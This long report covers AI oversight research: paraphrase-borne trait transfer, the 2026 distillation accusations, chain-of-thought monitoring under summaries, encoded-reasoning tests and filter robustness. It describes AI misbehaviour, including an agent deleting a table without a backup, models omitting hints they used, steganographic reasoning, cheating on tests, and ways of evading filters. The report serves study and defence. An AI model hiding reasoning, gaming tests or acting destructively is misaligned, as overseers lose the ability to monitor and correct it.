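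Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a paraphrasing model's own trait passes to a student model trained on its paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it faithfully paraphrase a thousand sentences on other subjects. They kept only paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 for fidelity, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. When the paraphraser had been told to love dolphins, its student chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a student of a neutral paraphraser did. The increase was 11 points for eagles and only two or three points for elephants and wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls.

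The content of the sentences hardly mattered. When a dolphin-loving model paraphrased insults about dolphins, its student still favoured dolphins by 18 points. So a rewriter can preserve somebody else's meaning and add a trace of its own, somewhat as Claude's translations of human essays carry Claude's watermark. The experiment doesn't show whether a neutral rewriter would erase a trait already in the text, and it covered only one small model and its preferences among animals. The researchers inspected some flagged paraphrases by hand, but they didn't have people systematically check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

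Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a different model as the rewriter in *Phantom Transfer*, a study of deliberately tampered training data. Rewriting usually weakened the transfer of the teacher's preference to the student but did not stop it, even when the two came from different model families. Across eight combinations of student and topic, the students named the teacher's favourite in 58% of relevant answers when the researchers only deleted a random tenth of the data, and in 36% when the second model paraphrased all of it. Students trained on clean data almost never named it. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems too dismissive, since paraphrasing removed more than a third of the effect on average. But it increased the effect in one of the eight cases, so it is not a reliable safeguard.

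This result is hard to explain if the trait depends only on a few exact tokens and a shared base model. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations during their initial training, so they all link a certain tone or framing to the same topic. A faithful paraphrase keeps some of that tone. The transfer was also stronger for open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, which give a teacher more room to express a preference. If this explanation is right, the experiments with number sequences and ordinary prose may involve different signals, and only the signal in the number sequences closely resembles a watermark.

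Rewriting can remove evidence of where training data came from but leave inherited behaviour in place. The support for this comes from separate experiments: Pan and colleagues measured watermarks and test scores, while Draganov and colleagues measured a preference that survived. A direct test would give one teacher model both a watermark and a trait, rewrite its answers, train a student model on them and check the student for both.

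A behaviour that survives rewriting is poor evidence of which model was the teacher. A student that likes dolphins could have learned this from many models or from a nature magazine. For safety, the behaviour matters more than its source, and investigators can test for it directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies acquired traits from how training changed the student's weights. This requires the student and its base model, but not the training data. Gisler and colleagues suggest examining the model that generated the data and tracking where the data came from, which would require a record kept alongside it.

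### The distillation disputes of 2026

Suspicions that Chinese laboratories were training on American models' answers go back some years. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, extract large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

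Anthropic's evidence came almost entirely from its own records and those of other companies. It matched IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, and in some cases industry partners had seen the same activity. It attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and it traced some of DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges to particular researchers. The more than 13 million exchanges it attributed to MiniMax fitted that company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

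Some of the evidence was the text of prompts that the accused had sent. Anthropic received variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at a few valuable skills. The post cites no output from the rivals' finished models and no inherited watermark. The EU's marking duty took effect only in August, so the answers used for training may not have been watermarked.

According to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, users noticed in January that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar treats this as a signal that Moonshot trained the model on Anthropic's data. It is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because people post many conversations with Claude online and a model could pick up the name from those. The name would also be among the first things to disappear if another model rewrote the training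 data.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In July, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation after the release of Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations.

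In a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI along with the three companies from Anthropic's February post. The agencies alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also said the companies drew on variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If that is right, the companies' student models had several teachers, and Pan and colleagues found that inherited watermarks are harder to detect in that situation.

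On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI linked a core group of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence.

Account records can show who collected the answers, but not what happened to them afterwards. A company might train on all of them, use a few to test its own model or throw them away. An inherited watermark, if it survived, could help show whether the company trained on them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) observes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. The evidence that a campaign took place is therefore stronger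 than any estimate of how much it contributed to a particular model.

Most public replies came from the Chinese government and outside experts. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the state-run *Global Times*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back China's progress.

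*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' allegations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry also argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation and that the US was applying a double standard. This argument defends distillation in general but doesn't explain the account records. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate method but objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission.

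## Does chain-of-thought monitoring survive a summary or paraphrase in between?

A monitor can usually work with a faithful paraphrase of a model's reasoning. A summary may leave out what the monitor needs, and a final answer often does. Researchers have measured this loss fairly well for final answers, but there is little evidence on summaries.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to free up disk space. The agent writes in its reasoning that a table of orders looks unused, that it can't confirm this, and that it will skip the backup because it would take an hour. Then it deletes the table. A log of its actions shows one deletion, which may be just what the company wanted, while the reasoning shows that the agent was guessing. That doubt is part of the reasoning's meaning, so a faithful paraphrase keeps it in some form, but a summary such as "identified and removed unused tables" leaves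 it out.

### Why written reasoning helps a monitor

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons, "necessity" and "propensity", why a model's reasoning may contain what a monitor is meant to detect.

Necessity arises because nearly all language models use the Transformer architecture, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only through the text, because the model reads the tokens it has already written before it produces the next. If a problem takes more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results, as people do with long division on paper. Propensity is the habit of writing out reasoning even when the model could manage without it.

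Monitoring is more reliable when a model has to write out its reasoning to do a task (necessity) than when it only tends to (propensity), because further training could change that tendency. Deleting a table takes little reasoning, so the company in the example relies on propensity. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the most severe risks would involve enough planning that a model would have to write it out, but they leave open whether all of them would.

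The monitor must also be able to read what the model writes. Models learn to write from human text, so by default people can follow their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could change if developers train much more heavily on outcomes alone, reward reasoning for looking good, or adopt architectures that keep intermediate results as numbers instead of words.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The company built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

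- Intervention tests change something in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that this affected the agent's behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether a monitor can tell which one the model used.
- Outcome tests check whether a monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as cheating on a coding task.

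*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for OpenAI's score, which multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it passes. A monitor that catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

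In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning also tended to be easier to monitor. One test of reasoning about sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, was a clear exception, with very low monitorability. OpenAI found no meaningful decline in monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs, but cautions that much larger runs could cause one.

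Even the raw reasoning doesn't help a monitor that can't judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade 59 security analyses by an open DeepSeek model. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. It graded 42% of the analyses correctly. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case the jury accepted a claim that certain characters in a string would cause a buffer overflow, although the functions involved all stop reading at the same character. Two people who judged the same analyses agreed moderately well, so the task was difficult but possible.

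### What a provider's summary leaves out

People outside Anthropic and OpenAI now normally see only a summary of the models' reasoning. Both companies' developer interfaces return summaries typically written by a cheaper model, and Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as its summaries, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Anthropic used to show more, and OpenAI's 2025 tests listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the outside models whose full reasoning was accessible. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can still read all of its reasoning.

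Sometimes the summary is missing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompt settings. The models used between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning on average, but the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases. An outside monitor relying on summaries would have had nothing to read in those cases.

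Li and colleagues expect a summary to drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction. It may also make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. They did not test this, but it is plausible, because a summariser designed to give a clear account is likely to omit a doubt that the model later dropped. In the database example, the doubt about the orders table is the most useful sentence in the text.

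A direct test would give the same monitor the raw reasoning, the summary or only the answer, and count how much misbehaviour it caught each time. Algaba and others made the nearest comparison, testing how well readers could predict whether an answer was correct. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, report that how much summaries and full reasoning helped in that study varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether the reader saw the question. The results therefore don't give a single figure for how much is lost when a summary replaces the full reasoning, and a monitor that predicts errors well may still be poor at spotting misbehaviour.

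In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten reasoning problems in the style of a law school admission test, along with an AI's answers. One group saw only the answers, another saw the full reasoning first, and a third saw a summary beside each answer. The summary group did about as well as the answer-only group. A summary that doesn't help people solve a problem may not help them notice a mistake in the AI's answer either, although solving and checking are different tasks.

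The wording of an explanation can also sway AI overseers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested five AI overseers on recommendations that came with no explanation, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a walkthrough that falsely claimed to have checked a requirement. The overseers' decisions depended on the claims of checking, not just on the length of the text. The explanations came from templates, so the experiment provides little evidence about what real summaries omit, but it suggests that a summariser should be careful with words like "verified".

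The same paper also describes a dashboard that collects every complaint about prices in one panel, which preserves the wording of each complaint but not which restaurant it was about. A summary of an agent's work could likewise report that "one table failed a check" and leave the monitor unable to tell which.

A summary usually keeps the conclusion and shortens the argument, which is a problem because monitors rely on the conclusion even when they have the whole argument. Yeadon and colleagues had eight AI monitors look for errors in 237 physics solutions by three frontier models. When the monitors also received the correct answer, they caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with a wrong result, but no more of the 24 solutions that reached the right result through a flawed argument.

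The researchers then told seven of the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was the correct one. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. Monitors had earlier found the exact first error in 177 cases without any reference answer, but they now passed the solution in 98 of those cases. If a false endorsement can lead a monitor to pass an error it has already found, a confident summary might do something similar, although Yeadon and colleagues didn't test summaries.

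Companies have a safety argument for hiding the raw reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that showing it to users would let them report problems, but could also push developers, for legal and reputational reasons, to train the reasoning to look safe. Reasoning trained that way might no longer reflect how the model makes decisions. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation on whether to show it. A summariser may ease the pressure by giving users something presentable while the company's own monitors read the original. Hiding the reasoning also has a commercial benefit, because it gives rivals less to train on.

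### When the model writes its own short version

A reasoning model also rewrites its own work when it condenses its reasoning into an answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how often the answer leaves out an influence that the reasoning mentions. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer key.

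The models produced about 35,000 responses. Young kept the 10,506 in which the model chose the wrong option the hint pointed to, then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning leaves it out | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

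A monitor that searched only the answers would have found the hint in 33% of cases, compared with 88% for one that searched the reasoning. The headline figure of 55.4% is a share of all cases in which the model followed the hint. Of the 9,222 cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out in 63%.

How often a model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning varied widely: 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B, 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and 93.0% for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a word from the list. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. When models followed a professor, they mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer in 59% of cases. When they used leaked or stolen information, they mentioned it only in the reasoning in 63% of cases.

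Searching for words is a crude method. The list for one kind of hint included "source" and the list for another included "pattern", and a physics solution can use either word without referring to a hint. Reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, so accidental matches are more likely there than in a short answer. Some models might also have picked the same wrong option without any hint. Accidental matches probably don't explain the whole gap, though, because words like "stolen" and "leaked" seldom come up in a science question, and the gap was larger than average for the hints associated with those words.

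The omission isn't necessarily deceptive either. A multiple-choice question calls for an answer and perhaps a reason, and nobody asked these models to list everything that influenced them. Young suggests the gap comes from training that rewards only correct answers. Whatever the cause, a monitor should not treat an answer as a summary of the reasoning behind it.

In OpenAI's preliminary tests, researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. This improved monitoring more when the monitor could read the new reasoning that the question prompted than when it saw only the new answer.

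### Paraphrasing to look for hidden codes

An overseer can also add a rewriter on purpose, to guard against *encoded reasoning*, in which a model's choice of words carries intermediate results that a reader can't see. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences and could phrase each in three equally good ways. Each choice can carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the whole text can carry about 158 bits beyond its plain meaning.

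If a second model chooses every wording independently of the original, those 158 bits disappear and the argument stays. The data processing argument for watermarks also applies to a hidden code. As with watermarks, partial rewording is less effective. If the second model redraws each sentence with probability one half, about 33 bits remain.

That gives the overseer a simple test:

1. The model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems.
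2. A second model rewords the reasoning and keeps the meaning of every step.
3. The first model continues from the reworded version and gives its answers.
4. The overseer compares the accuracy of those answers with the usual accuracy.

If a model's accuracy stays the same after a second model paraphrases its reasoning, the first model probably didn't need anything hidden in the wording. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have contained a code, but the second model may also have garbled an equation, or the unfamiliar style may have made the first model less accurate.

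*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) showed that a model can, in principle, hide its reasoning in harmless-looking wording. After GPT-3.5 was trained to carry an intermediate result this way, it gave the answer that matched a user's political views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered without intermediate steps. The model didn't develop this by itself, though, and the paper cites earlier tests in which rewording made little difference to models' performance on maths and logic problems.

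Roger and Greenblatt also measured how well paraphrasing removes hidden information. They built several ways of hiding messages in text, some adapted from watermarks, and had GPT-3.5 reword the texts. Under the right conditions, no more than about 3 bits survived per kilobyte of text. The 100 sentences in the example might come to 10 kilobytes, so roughly 30 of the 158 bits could survive, enough to pass on a short number but not much of a long calculation.

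The paraphraser has to be too weak to read the code, or it might carry the code over, but good enough to keep the argument intact. GPT-3.5's rewording preserved nearly all of GPT-4's advantage on maths questions, but lowered the quality score by 8% on a broad set of everyday requests. The extra step added about 50% to the waiting time and, at October 2023 prices, 5% to the cost. The paper warns that rewording could damage the answers too much if the best models ever become far more capable than the best model that can't use such codes.

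Liu and colleagues turned the test into a score. Let p be the probability that a model gives its original answer after its own reasoning, and p′ the probability after a paraphrase of that reasoning. The score is

(log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p)

The score is near 0 if rewording changes nothing and approaches −1 if the answer becomes very unlikely. If the answer's probability falls from 90% to 30%, the score is −0.84. But a fall from 99.9% to 99% gives −0.82, even though the answer is still almost certain. A single score can therefore look alarming when the probability has barely changed. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the scores for many questions with those from the same model before the suspect training.

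To check the method, Liu and colleagues trained copies of an open seven-billion-parameter model to reason badly in different ways, including writing in a fixed code. They report that their scores told these models apart. They chose puzzles that a similar model nearly always solved with written reasoning and mostly failed without it. This choice matters because a model that ignores its own reasoning would pass the paraphrase test, since rewording wouldn't affect its answers. A second score, which they call necessity, catches this by removing the reasoning. Their experiments show that the test can find a code that researchers trained into a model, but not whether today's commercial models use one.

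A paraphrase seems to weaken a monitor very little. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) asked AI judges to find the step where a run went wrong, then had DeepSeek V4 Pro reword the reasoning at that step in 285 records.

| Judge | Original wording | Error step reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1% correct | 62.5% correct |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.6% correct | 58.9% correct |

Both changes are well within the margin of error of about ±4 points. A simple text classifier found every error step in the original records but missed 12 after the rewording, presumably because it relied more on exact words. The experiment reworded only one step in each record, so a monitor might do worse if a second model rewrote the whole text.

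Rewording can also leave hidden information intact. If ten points can come in any order, the order alone can carry about 22 bits, and a faithful paraphrase normally keeps it. A choice of five examples from ten equally good ones can carry another 8. Roger and Greenblatt note that a weak paraphraser may be unable to determine whether two instructions in a program can be safely swapped. A clean result therefore rules out only codes that depend on wording. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices, such as an obscure example where a standard one would do.

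### Training the reasoning to stay informative

Developers can lose evidence before a second model is involved. Training a model to write shorter reasoning saves money, but no fuller version exists from which to recover the steps it leaves out. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether further training can undo this kind of damage.

Their method rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For each prompt x, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for a piece of reasoning z with output o is

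(1/|o|) × [log p(o|x,z) − log((1/n) × Σ p(o|x,zₖ))]

Here |o| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2 given each of three other pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.35, so its own reasoning makes the output about 2.3 times as likely as average, and the reward is positive. Vague reasoning that would fit any output equally well gets a reward of zero.

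The training focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without that penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings, which paraphrase tests are used to detect.

In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning. An AI judge rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On a set of hard science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the saving in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The original loss was modest, and the ratings don't measure whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

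In the second experiment, Anwar and colleagues measured detection directly, using a small model that had learned in earlier training to cheat on programming tests with almost no sign of it in its reasoning. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while its false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model to write more raised detection to only 3.9%, so length was not the main reason for the improvement. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, which makes it a weak safeguard by itself, but the improvement is large for a method that used no examples of misbehaviour.

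OpenAI describes a similar trade-off. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing standards for measuring monitorability and using the results in deployment decisions. Such measurements should be reported with the version of the reasoning the monitor read, since a good score on the raw text is weak evidence of what a customer can detect from a summary.

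### Who holds the original?

"Laundering" only partly describes these cases. A summary of Claude's reasoning still comes openly from Claude, so readers know which model did the work, but they lose the connection between an action and the reasoning that led to it. Whether that does harm depends mostly on who controls the rewriter and whether anyone keeps the original reasoning.

For the company whose agent deleted the orders table, the provider's summary has much the same effect as laundering. The company sees a tidy account, can't check it against the raw text and didn't choose the summariser. If the provider has kept the raw reasoning, its investigators can still find that the agent skipped the backup. If the provider deletes the raw text after a few days, both have only the summary.

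Rewriting could sometimes make oversight possible. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may one day have to train a model to translate another model's reasoning into text that a monitor can follow. The overseer would control the translator, but would still need a way to check its translations against what the first model did.

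An overseer who paraphrases a model's reasoning to remove hidden codes should also keep the original. Paraphrasing that removes a code also removes the evidence that the model was using one, so nobody could later work out from the paraphrase alone what the code was for.

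## What happens to content filters when work passes between models?

A good content filter can often detect a harmful request after another model has rewritten it, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning. Filters do much worse when a task is split among models from different companies, since each company's filter checks only the part sent to its own model.

### Filtering by words and by meaning

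The simplest content filters look for words on a list. A filter that looks for English phrases asking for a bank password misses an email that asks for one in Polish, and it may also block a bank's warning about such emails.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described how they screen traffic, according to *Exstill* (2026). They use *classifiers*, models that score how likely a text is to be harmful, and the system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how Anthropic trains its own:

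1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. It allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A model writes sample requests and answers on both sides of the line.
3. Other models paraphrase and translate the samples, which keep their original labels.
4. The classifier trains on all the versions.

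The third step trains the classifier to give the same result when the same content is worded differently. In the first generation, one classifier checked the request, and another rescored the answer after each new token and could stop it before it was complete.

### Do verdicts survive rewording?

Filters often react to wording as well as meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used a model to paraphrase chatbot responses and ran the results through six open filters. One filter gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

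Paraphrasing changed the verdict on fewer than 1% of the responses that a filter had confidently rated safe, but on between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. These figures overstate the risk from a single rewrite, because a response counted as changed if any one of its paraphrases got a different verdict. With ten paraphrases, a 7% chance for each would produce a rate of about 50%. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the meaning, so it may have missed some that changed the meaning and for which the new verdict was correct.

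Pinneri and Louizos then retrained the filters to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. The rate of changed verdicts, averaged over confidently safe, ambiguous and confidently unsafe responses, fell from 45% to 25% for one filter and from 35% to 7% for another. But consistency alone is a poor goal, because filters trained to match the average score became more consistent partly by rating nearly everything as safe. The researchers' preferred method avoided this, but two of the retrained filters changed their verdicts more often than before on safe text in an unfamiliar style, such as legalese or pirate talk.

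Translation has less predictable effects. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Yong, Menghini and Bach that translating unsafe requests into languages with little training data raised the failure rate of one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Newer models fail less often. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five companies in ten languages. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, and 22 of the configurations failed most often in English.

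Those two studies measured whether models refuse by themselves, but separate filters also make mistakes outside English. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several filters flag too few unsafe requests in other languages. Its own filter reached the best average F1 score for requests, 0.887. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested filters that supervise AI agents and found that open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much after translation, while the open models that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. Better training could correct such errors, because the text still contains the meaning the filter needs.

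### Reading the whole exchange

Some answers are ambiguous without the question. "Yes, twice that amount is fine" could refer to salt or sleeping pills, and a filter that reads only the answer can't distinguish the two. For this reason, Anthropic's classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reads the answer together with the request.

The first generation of classifiers blocked 95% of a set of test attacks, while Claude without classifiers blocked 14%. An early prototype refused 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but it required 23.7% more compute.

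Checking whole exchanges took even more computing, so Cunningham and colleagues added a less demanding first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier. In the final version, this stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations as it generates text. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and Anthropic puts the total extra computing at roughly 1%.

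| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Whole-exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would be wrongly refused about once every hundred days. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that earlier figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation system refused 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is closer to a third.

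The lowest weakness rate is also uncertain, because testers found only one weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the first-generation rate, they would have expected to find 3.7, but would still have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. The evidence for the large reduction in computing is much stronger.

A probe reads a model's internal activations and doesn't depend directly on exact wording, so it may suit work in which other models reword requests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report that their probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a model that read the text. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless records. Part of the gap may come from the probe's training on more than a million labelled passages. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals,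 so one company can't run it on another's closed model.

### When no filter sees the whole task

Suppose two people each hold a random digit, and the message is the last digit of the sum. With 3 and 9, the message is 2. Either digit alone leaves all ten messages equally likely, so even a perfect filter that saw only one digit would have zero bits of information about the message. Both digits together provide log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

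Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse combinations of models even when each model is safe by itself. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI increasingly found malicious users who appeared to work with several AI models, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

When a task passes between models, its meaning survives, but its parts end up on different companies' servers. Someone who could read all the parts together might well see what they were for, whereas rewriting watermarked text can permanently erase the evidence. The parts of a real task also usually reveal more than the digits do, because they tend to share a subject.

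The missing context can also hurt honest users. If an agent restates a hospital pharmacist's question for another company's model and leaves out the hospital, that company's filter receives only a stranger's question about dangerous doses.

### Monitoring accounts over time

A company can at least connect the parts that reach its own models. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose a checklist for each account. Experts list the components of each kind of harmful result. After every session, the system ticks any component the model produced, and it flags the account when one kind of result has enough ticks. Harmless sessions and repeats of earlier ones add no ticks. The checklist records what the model produced, so the user's stated reason for wanting it makes no difference.

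The ticks never expire, so honest users with long histories could be flagged by mistake. Suppose a category has four components, ticks on any three trigger a flag, and each harmless session has a 0.1% chance of ticking any given component. After 100 sessions, about 0.3% of honest users would be flagged. After 1,000 sessions, more than half would. Deleting old ticks would reduce these false alarms, but the system would then miss misuse spread over a long period.

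Isak and Dressman assume that each person keeps to one account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that also connects activity across accounts:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system groups the request with others of similar meaning from any account.
3. If a request looks suspicious or its group has gathered enough suspicion, another model reads the most relevant requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

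Grouping requests by meaning makes the monitor less sensitive to rewording, but not immune to it. In an early version, related requests that used different vocabulary could end up in different neighbouring groups, so Brown and colleagues let each request count towards several groups.

In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of the misuse campaigns and an ordinary monitor caught 55%, both with a false positive rate of about 1.5%. That is a useful gain, and around 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. But this false positive rate is about 30 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's production filter, and harmful conversations are probably much rarer in real traffic. Brown and colleagues found that the new monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

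*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that similarity between requests is, alone, little proof of an attack, because honest users often send similar requests. It also argues that monitoring for similar requests won't stop a persistent attacker who adapts to it.

### A small error rate and a million accounts

If a company checks one million innocent accounts with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it wrongly flags 1,000 of them. If another 100 accounts do misuse the model and the monitor catches 90, only about 8% of the 1,090 flagged accounts have misused it. If the company repeats the check every week for a year and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 51,000 accounts at least once.

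A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Of the accounts flagged in the single round, a check with a false positive rate of 1% and a catch rate of 90% would still flag 10 innocent accounts and 81 guilty ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which supports combining the probe with a classifier. A flagged account should therefore get a closer look before it is banned.

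Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. *Public Data. Public Sources*, from the campaign site No AI Lockout, cites Anthropic's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for that earlier period. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but this doesn't give the false positive rate, because some wrongly banned people never appeal and the bans cover many kinds of violation, including use from unsupported regions.

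### Identity checks and shared warnings

Account records are less useful if a banned person can open another account. A provider could ask for proof of identity before allowing access to sensitive capabilities, such as advanced computer security help. This would make new accounts harder to get, and it could reduce false alarms, because the filter could let verified security researchers do work it would block for unverified users. The argument is sensible, but it seems to rest more on reasoning than on measured results. Identity checks also do nothing about misuse of less capable models, and OpenAI notes that attackers can do real harm with mid-tier systems.

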